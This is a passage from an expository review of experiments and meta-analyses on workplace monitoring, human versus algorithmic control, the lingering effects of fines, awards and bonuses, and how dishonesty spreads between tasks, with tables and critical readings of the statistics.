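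*(De)motivational effects of feeling (dis)trusted* (Abraham and Krcal, 2026) reports an experiment that separates distrust from control. A manager's earnings depended more on one of two workers than on the other. Either the manager or a random device chose which worker had the greater responsibility, and the choice did not affect the workers' own pay. Workers given the smaller responsibility put in less effort when the manager had made the choice than when it was random. Nobody restricted or watched them, so the apparent distrust was enough to reduce their effort. Workers whom the manager had chosen to trust tried harder, but this effect was smaller and less robust.

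### What the pooled studies find

The experiments so far changed what monitoring meant while holding nearly everything else constant. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, can test whether such differences matter across workplaces. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 independent samples. It reports correlations, which can range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

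| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Counterproductive work behaviour | 11 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

A correlation of 0.09 is small. Monitoring accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in misconduct between employees (0.09 squared is 0.008). If 1,000 metered clerks and 1,000 unmetered ones were divided equally into better-behaved and worse-behaved halves, a correlation of 0.09 between metering and being in the worse half would put about 545 metered clerks and 455 unmetered ones in that half. Siegel and colleagues added misconduct as an outcome at a reviewer's suggestion, after registering their plan. Only one of the 11 samples came from a laboratory, so heavier monitoring at troubled firms may explain some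 of the link.

Siegel and colleagues also estimate that the true correlation between monitoring and misconduct varies widely between studies, with a standard deviation of 0.16. If these correlations follow a bell curve, monitoring is associated with less misconduct in nearly three out of ten settings. For performance, the average correlation is near zero and the standard deviation is 0.10, so monitoring may be associated with modest gains in some settings and modest losses in others.

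The performance figure leaves open the possibility that metering sometimes works. Of the 32 performance samples, 24 came from laboratories, where participants did short tasks that often had no consequences for them. In one study, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. The eight field samples give a correlation of 0.04, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.11. Many field studies took place in call centres, where employers often introduce monitoring together with bonuses or redesigned jobs.

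#### Purpose, targets and feedback

If the harm comes from controlling monitoring, the correlations should be worse where employers use monitoring to enforce performance and better where they use it to help people develop. Siegel and colleagues tested this prediction and also examined two related features, performance targets and feedback. The number of samples is in brackets.

| Feature of the monitoring | Job satisfaction | Stress | Performance |
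|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose: help employees develop | Too few | Too few | 0.00 (2) |
| Purpose: maintain performance | −0.09 (4) | 0.07 (10) | −0.04 (17) |
| No purpose given | −0.17 (4) | −0.06 (5) | 0.03 (10) |
| With performance targets | −0.25 (2) | 0.04 (2) | −0.01 (4) |
| Without performance targets | −0.08 (5) | −0.01 (12) | −0.02 (24) |
| With feedback | −0.31 (2) | 0.27 (4) | 0.05 (6) |
| Without feedback | −0.10 (5) | −0.02 (11) | −0.02 (21) |

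Hardly any studies had examined monitoring meant to help employees, and the differences between the other purposes were too small and uncertain to interpret, so the test of purpose was inconclusive. There were also too few studies to test how any of the three features relates to misconduct, the outcome that matters most for spillovers.

Siegel and colleagues found only weak support for their prediction that targets make monitored workers less satisfied, though they count the prediction as supported. Only two samples had targets, the interval for those samples (−0.41 to −0.08) overlaps heavily with the interval for monitoring without targets (−0.25 to 0.10), and targets explained none of the variation between studies. Targets made no clear difference to stress.

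Informational monitoring is supposed to work by telling people how they are doing, so the result for feedback seems to contradict the distinction. The apparent harm from feedback may, however, reflect the difference between having a monitored job and spending an hour in an experiment. Both satisfaction samples with feedback came from the field, and all five without it came from laboratories. For stress, three of the four samples with feedback came from the field, and all 11 without it came from laboratories. Monitoring in general had a correlation with stress of 0.16 in the field and zero in the laboratory. Feedback can also be controlling, as when a screen shows a clerk all day that she is behind.

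#### Openness and intrusion

Daniel Ravid and his co-workers published another large meta-analysis in 2023, covering 94 samples. Scientific American reports that it included more than 23,000 people and found no correlation between monitoring and performance, while every type of monitoring tended to increase stress. Employees who understood how their employer monitored them and how it would use the data felt more fairly treated and more satisfied than those who did not.

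*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) is an earlier version with 73 samples and more detail about the purpose of monitoring. Monitoring to appraise performance or prevent losses correlated at −0.20 with employees' attitudes. Monitoring for development correlated at +0.20, as the distinction between help and distrust predicts, but that figure comes from three samples and its interval runs from −0.26 to 0.61. None of the studies of developmental monitoring measured stress.

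The two teams also disagree about monitoring without a stated purpose. Ravid and colleagues found that it was associated with more stress (0.19, from six samples), while Siegel and colleagues found no clear relationship (−0.06, from five). With so few samples, a handful of studies can change the result.

Ravid and colleagues' evidence on openness is firmer, because it comes from studies that directly compared more and less transparent monitoring. Transparency correlated with favourable attitudes at 0.24 across 13 samples, and invasiveness correlated with them at −0.17 across 17 samples. More invasive monitoring also went with lower performance (−0.22), though that figure comes from only six samples. Transparency had no clear relationship with performance. Being open with the claims clerk about the file counts might make her resent them less, but nobody has shown that it would improve her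 letters.

Who sees the data may also matter. FAU's *Article published* (2025) summarises a study by Wolff and Niessen in which 886 people imagined working under electronic monitoring. If managers could see the results, participants expected more intrusion on their privacy and more anxiety about being evaluated, and they were less accepting of the system.

König (2024), in *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, reviews this literature and reaches much the same averages, with no overall effect on performance and small links to strain and worse job attitudes. He suggests the links may be small because opposing effects cancel out. The discipline effect and crowding out would do that, as would gains in one part of a job and losses in another. For example, Scientific American mentions a 2020 study in which electronically monitored truck drivers were less likely to exceed their legal hours but more likely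 to crash. König also thinks many workers improve briefly and then return to their old routines.

### Whether a person or an algorithm is watching

If monitoring reduces motivation because workers read it as distrust, automating it might reduce the harm, since a machine has no opinion of anyone. But workers may also feel more constrained by a system that cannot understand their reasons. A clerk who spends 20 minutes on the phone with a grieving customer may expect that a manager would make allowances, but that software would record 20 minutes without a closed file.

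Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, found support for the second view in four experiments. In two of them, students thought up ideas for a theme park over Zoom. Some believed that a research assistant was monitoring and evaluating them, and others believed that an artificial intelligence was. The AI was a Zoom account labelled "AI Technology Feed". After three minutes, everyone received the same criticism for producing too few ideas, then worked alone on a similar task. Those under the supposed AI performed worse and criticised the surveillance more. In the second of these experiments, which had 117 participants and removed some differences between the conditions, such as a visible human face, students also reported less autonomy under the AI.

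Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025), in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, got a different result in an online job with real earnings. In each of five rounds, 244 agents had 90 seconds to drag sliders to the midpoint of a line. The agent and the principal each earned 12 points for every correct slider. Either the principal or an algorithm decided whether to control the agent by imposing a minimum of 4, 13 or 26 correct sliders. An agent who fell short of an imposed minimum earned nothing for that round.

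Dorner and Fellner-Röhling found that performance rose when the principal imposed the minimum and did not change when the algorithm did. They had predicted from Falk and Kosfeld's results that control would lower performance whoever imposed it. Even the highest minimum did no detectable harm. Each agent then received another 100 points and could send any of them to the principal, who would receive three times the amount sent and could send some back. Agents whom the principal had controlled were less likely to send anything.

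Human control succeeded on the slider task, but the loss appeared in a later decision that depended on goodwill and that the minimum did not cover. This makes it one of the clearer examples of a negative spillover from distrust. Control by the algorithm did not raise output, so it offered no way to get that gain without harming goodwill. The algorithm was also very simple: it imposed the minimum at random, and agents knew nothing about how it worked.

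Strobel (2025), in *The impact of process automation on performance*, compared two ways of awarding a bonus rather than two ways of monitoring workers. In the ordinary procedure, a manager saw how much effort a worker had chosen and then decided whether to pay. In the automated one, the manager set the required effort beforehand and could not change it. Workers chose significantly less effort under the automated procedure. Strobel had expected a stronger reaction when the manager, rather than chance, had chosen to automate, but who chose made no difference. Workers also rated the two procedures as equally fair and trustworthy. Their estimates of the effort needed for the bonus did differ between the procedures, so they may have been adjusting to a different expected standard rather than taking offence.

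Other recent experiments add to the variety:

- Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, found that people produced more when an AI would evaluate their work, but that its quality was lower for a given quantity.
- Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, recruited 1,491 volunteers to write fundraising messages for a charity. Evaluation by AI reduced effort by 11 to 14 per cent among those with little commitment to the cause and had no effect on the committed.
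- Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, had an AI manager give lower ratings and cut pay by 40 per cent. Workers were no less motivated and felt no less fairly treated, apparently because the AI's judgements upset them less than a person's did.

The volunteers' reactions are hard to explain with a simple theory of crowding out, in which the most motivated people have the most to lose. In Herz and Zihlmann's transcription job, the workers who had been trying hardest reacted worst to control, but among the volunteers, commitment to the cause seems to have protected people. One difference is that the volunteers were committed to hungry families, who had not chosen the evaluator, whereas the transcribers were working for the employer who had imposed the limit.

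### Predicting reactions in advance

These results are easy to explain after the fact. If people work worse under an algorithm, one can say it felt controlling because it could not make allowances, and if they mind it less than a manager, one can say it felt less controlling because nobody was judging them. Strobel cites five studies by Raveendhran and Fast in which people found tracking by humans more controlling, the opposite of what Schlund and Zitek found. A theory that fits both outcomes does not predict either one unless its proponents can specify beforehand whether the inability to make allowances or the absence of human judgment will matter more.

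The distinction is better supported when an experimenter changes only the reason for monitoring. Enzle and Anderson's participants reacted as it implies. In their last experiment, Schlund and Zitek, who registered their predictions in advance, asked 814 people to imagine working in a call centre. People expected to lose less autonomy and to resist less when algorithmic surveillance was described as a way of helping workers develop rather than evaluating them. But they were only predicting how they would react.

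A survey of blue-collar workers at 29 organisations in Germany was less encouraging. Siegel, König and Jörg, in *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, asked how many kinds of monitoring each worker was under and whether its purpose seemed to be control or support. More monitoring went with more stress. The researchers had again registered their predictions, expecting this link to be strongest among workers who thought the purpose was control and weakest among those who thought it was support, but they found neither pattern. Supervisors who involved staff in decisions and influential works councils, which represent employees, did not soften the effects either.

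One survey cannot refute the distinction. A study needs far more people to detect that one factor changes the effect of another than to detect the effect itself, and workers who answer a single questionnaire may call a system controlling because they are already unhappy. The survey does suggest that a stated purpose has less influence in an established job than in an hour-long experiment. The claims clerk has seen what happens to colleagues with low file counts, and she will probably trust that more than a memo about professional development.

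To test whether the distinction predicts anything, researchers would have to measure how controlling a system seems before they know its effects. They could ask employees at one site to rate descriptions of several forms of monitoring as pressure or help, then randomly assign the systems to other sites. If the ratings predicted how well people did the unmonitored parts of their jobs, an employer could use them to choose between systems. Schnedler and Vadovic's experiment comes closest. They named two features that should make control acceptable and then tested both, but in a game with a single decision, where participants could withhold only one kind of work.

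## What remains after a fine, an award or a monitor is withdrawn

An insurer that regrets metering its clerks can switch off the software, but their motivation may not return. Metering no longer disciplines the clerks once it stops, so their behaviour afterwards is also a clue to how it affected them while it ran.

In the first model, a meter that reduced the clerk's motivation by 1 unit still raised her output from 5 files an hour to 5.5. A meter with half the disciplining effect and no effect on motivation would have had the same result, so a weak response during a scheme is poor evidence of crowding out. When her manager removes the meter, her output returns to 5 if she kept her motivation, but falls to 4.5 if she lost some and the loss lasts.

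Weak discipline cannot explain a fall below the starting level, since at worst it adds nothing. But the clerk may still care as much as before if the penalty only lowered her estimate of her chances of success, as in Bénabou and Tirole's account. The meter may have done harm even if she returns to 5, because her motivation could have dropped while she was metered and recovered afterwards.

### The day-care fine

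The best-known case concerns parents rather than workers. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late, but the contract set no penalty. After counting late collections for four weeks, the researchers introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents who came ten or more minutes late owed 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child, when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. They paid the owner at the end of the month, and the teachers who waited got nothing extra. At the start of week 17, the centres posted a notice cancelling the fine without giving a reason.

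| Late collections per centre per week | Six fined centres | Four other centres |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First four weeks of the fine (weeks 5–8) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Rest of the fine (weeks 9–16) | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

In the fined centres, which had about 34 children each, late collections rose from roughly one per 20 children to one per nine. They stayed at that level for the last four weeks, after which nobody kept count.

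The sample is small, at ten centres, but lateness rose more at every one of the six fined centres than at any of the four without a fine. If the fine had made no difference, a random choice of six centres would produce this result about once in 210 tries.

Gneezy and Rustichini's 1998 draft of *A Fine is a Price* includes an eleventh centre that was also fined but where lateness did not rise. It averaged 6.25 late collections a week before the fine, 6.3 during it and 5 afterwards. The published article omits this centre. According to a footnote in the article, recordings from two of the original twelve centres were incomplete, but the draft mentions only one such centre and gives averages for the other in every period. The omission makes the result look more consistent than it was, but the result holds with the centre included. The fined centres then average 7.8 late collections a week before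 the fine, 15.0 during it and 16.8 afterwards, and a pattern this strong would occur by chance about once in 165 tries.

#### A price, or news about the owner

Gneezy and Rustichini give two main explanations and say that they cannot refute either. The more famous one, reflected in their title, is that parents at first saw a teacher who waited as generous and felt they should not abuse her patience. The fine then put a price on her time, and people feel free to buy as much of a service as they find convenient. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, who set out to replicate the study in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, describe this as crowding out the parents' earlier social motives.

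The idea that the fine turned the teacher's favour into a paid service explains the rise in lateness more easily than its persistence. Once the fine ended, the teacher was again waiting at no charge, so parents should have felt obliged to her again. Slow learning is a weak explanation, because parents had adjusted to the fine within a few weeks. Gneezy and Rustichini therefore add a third norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity", and concede that using three norms to explain three facts is not ideal.

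The other explanation doesn't require anyone's conscience to change. Suppose a father values being late at 15 shekels. The contract doesn't specify a penalty, but he thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that one more late arrival will make the owner expel his child, which he would count as a loss of 1,000. Lateness has an expected cost of 20, so he comes on time. Then the owner announces a fine of 10. The father concludes that this is the worst she will do, and he starts coming late. When she cancels the fine, he still knows that she is lenient, so he keeps coming late and no longer pays for it.

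The price explanation fits the same invented numbers if the 20 is guilt and the fine removes it permanently. His motivation has then changed, whereas under the first explanation he has only learned what the rule really means. Gneezy and Rustichini also mention a third possibility, that lateness sustains itself. A teacher already waiting for three children loses little by waiting for a fourth, so each parent has less reason to hurry when others are late.

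An owner who wants punctual parents again would need to know which explanation is right. If parents have merely learned that she is lenient, she can announce that families who are repeatedly late will lose their place. If they still care about the teacher but think the fee made up for keeping her late, it may be enough to explain that she is missing her bus. Researchers could separate the two explanations with a fine that the city imposed at every centre. This would still put a price on lateness, but parents would learn little from it about how strict any particular owner was prepared to be.

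Another of Gneezy and Rustichini's experiments favours the price account. They paid students a flat 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an intelligence test and offered some of them more for each correct answer. Those offered a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those offered nothing extra. The students had no owner's leniency to judge, so mentioning a small payment seems to have changed how they saw the task. But the researchers did not withdraw the payment, so the experiment cannot explain why the Haifa parents kept arriving late after the fine ended.

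Late fees do not always backfire. In *La construction d'une sanction*, Deschamps and Pénin studied the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which began charging parents who collected their children late from its leisure centres. After a year, lateness had fallen significantly. The town did not assign the penalty at random, so the design is weaker than that of the Haifa study, but the result is enough to show that fines can work in a very similar setting. Gneezy and Rustichini expected this, noting that many American day-care centres charge large fees that grow with the delay and seem to have few late parents. Those centres also announce the fee at the start of the year, so parents never spend time imagining a worse penalty.

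### Hand washing in hospitals

Staats, Dai and colleagues studied a case closer to ordinary metering in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (2017). Caregivers in 71 hospital units wore radio badges that recorded whether they used the hand-sanitiser dispensers. The units switched the system on at different times over three years, so the researchers could separate its effect from general trends in hand hygiene.

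UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that caregivers used the dispensers 28.4 times per bed per day in the 17 days before tracking began and 46 times at launch, while the behavior of staff without badges did not change. Use kept rising until the twentieth month, then declined. By the third year it was back to its first-month level, still well above the level before tracking.

So far there is little sign of crowding out. The units where staff already washed their hands most improved more than the others. If tracking had offended conscientious staff, those units should have responded worst, as Herz and Zihlmann's hardest-working transcribers did.

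The evidence for crowding out comes from the units that stopped the tracking. There were nine, according to Staats and colleagues' 2015 conference summary. Their dispensers continued to record total use, and hand washing fell below its level before the badges were introduced. UCLA Anderson Review reports a fall of 19 per cent, from 35 uses per bed per day before the study to 28.4 afterwards. The starting average for all the units is also given as 28.4, so one of these figures may be a misprint, but the published abstract confirms that use fell. The gradual decline under continued tracking was much too slow to explain the fall. The researchers calculate that, at that rate, hand washing would have taken ten years to return to its starting level.

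In Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*, Hengchen Dai, one of the researchers, interpreted the result as crowding out. She suggested that fear of penalties had replaced the caregivers' own reasons for washing, so they had neither when the tracking stopped. She added that the team had no data on the underlying psychology.

The main rival explanation is that the nine units differed from the rest in some other way. They were not chosen at random, and a hospital may abandon a monitoring system because the unit is already in difficulty. Levin, Razon and colleagues (2019), in *Obstacles to the successful introduction of an electronic hand hygiene monitoring system*, describe an intensive care unit where a similar system failed and had to be removed. If the reported figures are right, the nine units also started well above the average for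 all units and ended level with it. Units that were doing unusually well when the counting began would tend to fall back toward the average anyway. The measure is uses per bed, so it could also fall if fewer beds were occupied.

When the hospital stopped tracking hand washing after years of doing so, staff might also have concluded that management no longer thought it important. A nurse who drew that conclusion could care about her patients as much as ever and still give the rule less weight when she was busy. In that case, the harm came from how the hospital ended the tracking rather than from the years of tracking. The top freelancers on Upwork also reacted badly to an unexplained end to monitoring, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

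*Can electronic monitoring systems improve hand hygiene?*, from Becker's ASC, summarises a smaller study that introduced monitoring three times, at six-month intervals, in a Toronto rehabilitation unit. Staff used the dispensers more when the system was in place. Their use declined as monitoring continued, and the decline ended when a new monitoring period began. This looks more like attention fading and reviving than a lasting loss of motivation, although staff who expect the monitor to return may behave differently from those whose unit has abandoned it.

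### An award for turning up on time

Rewards can have the same kind of after-effect. Gubler, Larkin and Pierce (2016), in *Motivational Spillovers from Awards*, studied a company with five industrial laundries in the American Midwest, one of which introduced an attendance award. Workers qualified each month by arriving on time every day and having no unexcused absences. According to PsyPost's *Employee recognition programs can reduce firm-level productivity* (2016), managers praised the qualifying workers at a plant-wide meeting, and one of them won a $75 gift card in a draw. If half of the plant's 33 workers qualified, a place in the draw was worth less than five dollars.

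The figures below are averages across workers and come from the online appendix to *Motivational Spillovers from Awards*. The efficiency score measures how fast the workers did their laundry tasks.

| | Award plant, before | Award plant, during | Other plants, before | Other plants, during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time recorded as tardy | 7% | 6% | 4% | 5% |
| Time absent | 2% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Single absences | 1% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
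| Efficiency score | 122.1 | 122.9 | 110.0 | 122.3 |
| Workers in the attendance data | 33 | 33 | 185 | 106 |

Tardiness fell slightly at the award plant while absence tripled. Gubler and colleagues found that some of the absence was gaming. Workers used sick days to stay eligible, because a worker who was running late would lose the award by clocking in but could keep it by calling in sick. The company probably lost more from a missing worker than from a late one.

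The award's incentive also lapsed for part of the month whenever a worker came in late. Someone who was late on the fifth, for example, had nothing more to gain from punctuality until the next month began. During these lapses, workers with a history of lateness went back to their old habits, as one would expect if the award had only disciplined them. Workers with excellent earlier attendance, like the hospital units, fell below their starting level, becoming less punctual than they had been before the award existed.

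But these spells did not occur at random. A worker whose car breaks down on the fifth of the month loses her eligibility and may well be late on the sixth for the same reason. To rule this out, one would have to compare her punctuality after losing eligibility with her punctuality after a first late arrival in a month before the award began.

The effect on other work is harder to attribute to chance car trouble. Workers whose attendance had been above average became 8 per cent less efficient at daily laundry tasks, which the award did not cover. Effort substitution is an unlikely cause, since arriving on time takes no effort away from sorting and folding once the shift has started. Gubler and colleagues attribute the drop to unfairness, because these workers had been punctual for years without thanks and now saw the company celebrate colleagues for a single good month. The plant's daily productivity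 fell by a net 1.4 per cent, according to PsyPost.

This loss is relative to the other four plants. Average efficiency barely moved at the award plant but rose by 12 points at the others. Over the same period, the number of workers with efficiency scores at those plants fell from 174 to 99. If slower workers left, the average would have risen without anybody working faster. Gubler and colleagues estimated changes for individual workers, which should reduce this problem, and their method rarely found an effect when applied to randomly chosen groups. Neither precaution can rule out another change at the only plant with the award, such as a new supervisor whom the best workers disliked.

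The punctuality award lasted a little under a year. *The dark side of employee awards* (Roberto, 2013) reports that senior executives ended it because they felt it rewarded behaviour the company should be able to expect. Workers, however, could have concluded from the prize that punctuality was something extra.

### Bonuses that changed what absence meant

*When Bonuses Backfire* (Alfitian, Sliwka and Vogelsang, 2023) reports a randomised trial of whether a bonus would reduce absence among apprentices at 232 shops of a retail chain.

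Workplace Insight's *Attendance bonuses actually increase employee absence, claims new research* describes a year-long scheme in which some apprentices earned a point for every month without an absence. Three points were worth either 60 euros or an extra day of holiday, so a year without absences earned 240 euros or four days. A control group had no bonus. The cash bonus raised absence by about 50 per cent, or more than five days a year for each apprentice, while the holiday bonus made no difference.

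According to the study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economists' trials, the increase continued after the bonus ended. It came mainly from the most recently hired apprentices, and in a survey those offered cash regarded absence as more acceptable. New recruits know least about what a firm considers normal, so they had the most to infer from a bonus for turning up. This pattern fits a lasting change in what people think the rule means better than a loss of enthusiasm for shop work, which should have affected established apprentices at least as much.

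Changes in belief and changes in motive are not fully separable here, because apprentices offered cash also felt less guilty about being absent. Someone who used to come to work with a cold because staying at home felt wrong may still want to be a decent colleague, but now believe that decent colleagues stay at home. The change in his belief about the norm has also changed his motive for coming in. An employer might reverse this by correcting the belief, for example by showing him how rarely his colleagues are absent, but that would not work on someone who knows the norm and has stopped caring about it.

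AERA's *Study Snapshot* (2019) summarises research by Robinson, Gallus and colleagues on school attendance awards. They found that awards announced in advance did not improve attendance while they were on offer, except among middle school students, and reduced it afterwards.

Withdrawal does not always leave performance below its original level. The Kenyan herdsmen kept part of their improvement after the supervisor's calls stopped, perhaps because they could still use what he had told them about their work.

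## Whether breaking one rule leads people to break others

Metering work gives people an opportunity to cheat, and cheating may change how they behave afterwards. Suppose a claims clerk closes files she hasn't read to reach her weekly target. If this makes her more likely to inflate her travel expenses, the target does the company more harm than a few badly handled claims.

Someone who breaks one rule might go on to break another for at least three reasons. The psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds that people learn what they are like partly by observing their own behavior, as an outsider would. By this theory, a clerk who closes files unread without a good excuse concludes that she is someone who cuts corners, and acts accordingly. She might instead get used to cheating, so that each dishonest act bothers her less. Or she might have been dishonest all along, and closing the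 files didn't change her character.

Some workers may simply be more dishonest than others, which makes workplace records hard to interpret. Suppose that 20 of 100 clerks are dishonest and have an 80 per cent chance of breaking any given rule, while the other 80 have a 5 per cent chance. On average, 20 clerks will close unread files, and 13 of them will also inflate their expenses. Only 7 of the 80 who read their files will inflate theirs, even though neither offence causes the other. To show that cheating changes people, a researcher has to induce some of them, chosen at random, to cheat and see what they do next.

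### Withdrawn papers and failed replications

Research on dishonesty has an unusually poor record. A well-known 2012 paper reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign a declaration at the top instead of the bottom. Several teams failed to repeat the result, and in 2021 outside analysts showed that someone had fabricated the insurance company data used in one of the paper's experiments. The journal withdrew the paper. Dan Ariely, a co-author, denies fabricating the data. Journals later withdrew other papers by another co-author, Francesca Gino, after Harvard concluded that she had committed research misconduct, which she denies. Many laboratories also worked together to repeat an experiment in which recalling the Ten Commandments had reduced cheating, and they did not find the effect.

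Analyses of genuine data can also mislead. *It's Ariely time* (2024) criticises a later paper on honesty pledges, co-written by Ariely, because its analysis departed from the registered plan, though the data were probably real. Ariely also co-wrote two of the studies of repeated cheating discussed below, so it matters whether other teams' data support their findings.

### Seeing someone else cheat

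In *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers*, Goerg, Himmler and König (2024) first examined how seeing someone else cheat affects people. They showed 278 people in a Berlin laboratory what an earlier participant had done when asked to report the number on one of six dice, which a computer had marked. That participant was paid the reported number in euros, whether or not it was true. About half the observers saw an honest report, and the rest saw a false one.

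The observers then did one of three tasks themselves. Some did the same dice task. Some said which side of a screen had more dots, in a task where the wrong answer often paid more. Others moved a figure past five red lights, where the rule was to wait but waiting cost money. A separate group judged the dots rule to be more similar to the dice rule than the red-light rule was.

In a second study, 162 more people saw an earlier dice report and later faced the red lights. Before the lights, some did the dice task themselves and could cheat, while for the others the computer accepted only the correct number.

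| Observer's task | Broke the rule after seeing honesty | Broke the rule after seeing cheating | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 64% | 84% | 0.02 |
| Dots | 52% | 72% | 0.02 |
| Red lights | 55% | 61% | 0.51 |
| Red lights, after a free dice report | 61% | 79% | 0.01 |
| Red lights, after a forced honest report | 71% | 71% | – |

Cheating spread from dice to dots as readily as from dice to dice, but hardly at all to the red lights. Goerg and colleagues conclude that it spreads more easily between similar rules, but their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The 20-point effect on dots was significant and the 6-point effect on red lights was not, but by a rough calculation the two differ by only about one standard error, so the difference between them may not be significant.

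They also estimated how much observers cared about the rules, assuming that each person values an action $x$ at

$$U(x) = \beta\,\pi(x) + \phi\,N(x)$$

where $\pi$ is the money it earns and $N$ is how appropriate other people consider it, on a scale from 1 to 4. The ratio $\phi/\beta$ is the amount of money someone would give up to behave one point more appropriately. Seeing a cheat cut it from 0.95 to 0.51 in the dice task, from 1.40 to 1.22 in the dots task and from 1.06 to 1.03 at the red lights. The order fits the similarity of the rules, though even the two larger drops fall short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07 and 0.09).

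#### When observers could cheat first

The second study comes closest to testing what a person's own cheating does. Among people free to misreport the dice, seeing a cheat raised their own dice cheating by 27 percentage points and their crossing of red lights by 18. If seeing the cheat affected red-light crossing only by tempting observers to cheat at dice, dividing 18 by 27 gives the effect of their own cheating. On that assumption, someone led to cheat at dice became about 68 points more likely to cross each red light. The 95 per cent interval is very wide, from about 11 points to an impossible 125.

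Goerg and colleagues assigned the honest and dishonest examples at random, so fixed character cannot explain the result. Self-perception can, because people learn nothing about themselves from a report that the computer forces on them. If so, freely chosen honesty should matter as much as freely chosen cheating, and judging by the table, it may have. People who were free to cheat crossed 69 per cent of the red lights on average, and those forced to be honest crossed 71 per cent, so the opportunity to cheat did not make the group as a whole less obedient. It seems to have had opposite effects on people who had seen a cheat and people who had seen honesty. This is tentative, because the difference between the free and forced versions could be due to chance (p is roughly 0.18).

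#### Tax evasion and stolen pens

Goerg and colleagues also hired 99 people for what looked like an ordinary library job, typing the details of books into a database for a fixed €30. For the first 25 minutes, about half instead collected figures from texts about celebrities who had evaded tax or been accused of it. Some of the others worked on books from the start, while the rest read biographies of the same celebrities without the tax passages. Everyone then spent two and a half hours alone with the books and a box of 20 pens, which they didn't need for the work.

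Fourteen of the 49 people who had read about tax evasion took pens, compared with one of the other 50. Those who had read about it did not work less, entering 108 books on average compared with 103 for the others. Another group had rated stealing at work as more similar to tax evasion than slacking is, so the result fits the idea that similarity matters.

However, the workers typed in the sums the celebrities had withheld, which may have made €30 seem stingy. The workers had also not broken any rule themselves before they took the pens, so the experiment is evidence that dishonesty spreads from one person to another. For the insurer, it suggests that clerks who hear about a director's false expenses may take stationery, even if they handle claims as carefully as before.

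### Cheating that moves elsewhere

*Spillover Effects of Monitoring: An Experiment on Lying*, which is unrelated to Belot and Schröder's coin-sorting study, found that tighter monitoring of one task made participants lie less in that task and significantly more in another. This is the opposite of what we would expect if lying in one task encouraged lying in the other. Participants reported their own payoffs in both tasks at the same time. In the monitored task, the experimenter either could not see the random draw that determined the true payoff, could see it, or could see it and fined anyone whose report didn't match. Lies in the other task never carried a penalty.

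One explanation is that people allow themselves a certain amount of dishonest gain. Someone who feels comfortable taking an extra €4 might claim €2 in each task, then claim all €4 in the second when the experimenter checks the first. She might also lie more because she resents the checks or wants to reach a certain income. None of these explanations requires one lie to make the next one easier, and the experiment cannot test whether it does because participants made both reports together.

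A clerk who can no longer inflate her file count might start inflating her mileage instead. But in a Berlin experiment, forcing people to report their dice rolls honestly hardly changed how many red lights they crossed overall.

### Getting used to dishonesty

*The brain adapts to dishonesty* (Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2016) provides the most direct evidence for habituation. Participants advised someone else on how many pennies were in a jar, and in some rounds they earned more by exaggerating. Their self-serving exaggerations grew with repetition. Brain scans showed that the signal in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, declined by an amount that depended on how dishonest the person had already been. This decline is consistent with fading guilt but doesn't prove it, and only 25 people were scanned.

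Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, returned to the data from Garrett's study, which Ariely had co-authored, and counted how many people ended a set of rounds by cheating at every opportunity. When exaggeration benefited the adviser at the other person's expense, 52 per cent did, compared with 8 per cent when it cost the adviser money and benefited the other person. The same people took part in both sets of rounds, and many cheated constantly in one but not the other, so any loss of scruples seems to have been specific to the payoffs.

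David Welsh and his colleagues found that cheating grows more when the temptation increases gradually. *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes one of their four experiments, in which 73 students solved mathematics problems in three rounds and paid themselves from an envelope. Hidden codes on the worksheets let the researchers identify who cheated.

| Group | Pay per correct answer in rounds 1, 2 and 3 |
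|---|---|
| Gradual | $0.25, $1.00, $2.50 |
| Abrupt | Nothing, nothing, $2.50 |
| Constant | $2.50, $2.50, $2.50 |

Students in the gradual group cheated at about twice the rate of those in the other groups. The abrupt group had no reason to cheat until the end, but the constant group had two rounds to get used to cheating for the full amount. If repetition alone wore down people's scruples, the constant group should have cheated heavily too. Self-perception theory fits better. A student who cheats for 25 cents can hardly blame the temptation, so she learns more about herself than she would by cheating for $2.50.

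Welsh's own explanation is moral disengagement, in which people stretch their excuses for small offences to cover larger ones. Reeck and Ariely looked at another of his experiments, with 92 people, and found that 26 per cent of those facing a gradual increase in opportunities to cheat ended up cheating continuously, against 7 per cent of those facing an abrupt one. People who made more excuses were more likely to cheat continuously. But everyone whom Reeck and Ariely classed as a continuous cheat had started cheating before Welsh's team asked about excuses, so the excuses may have followed the cheating.

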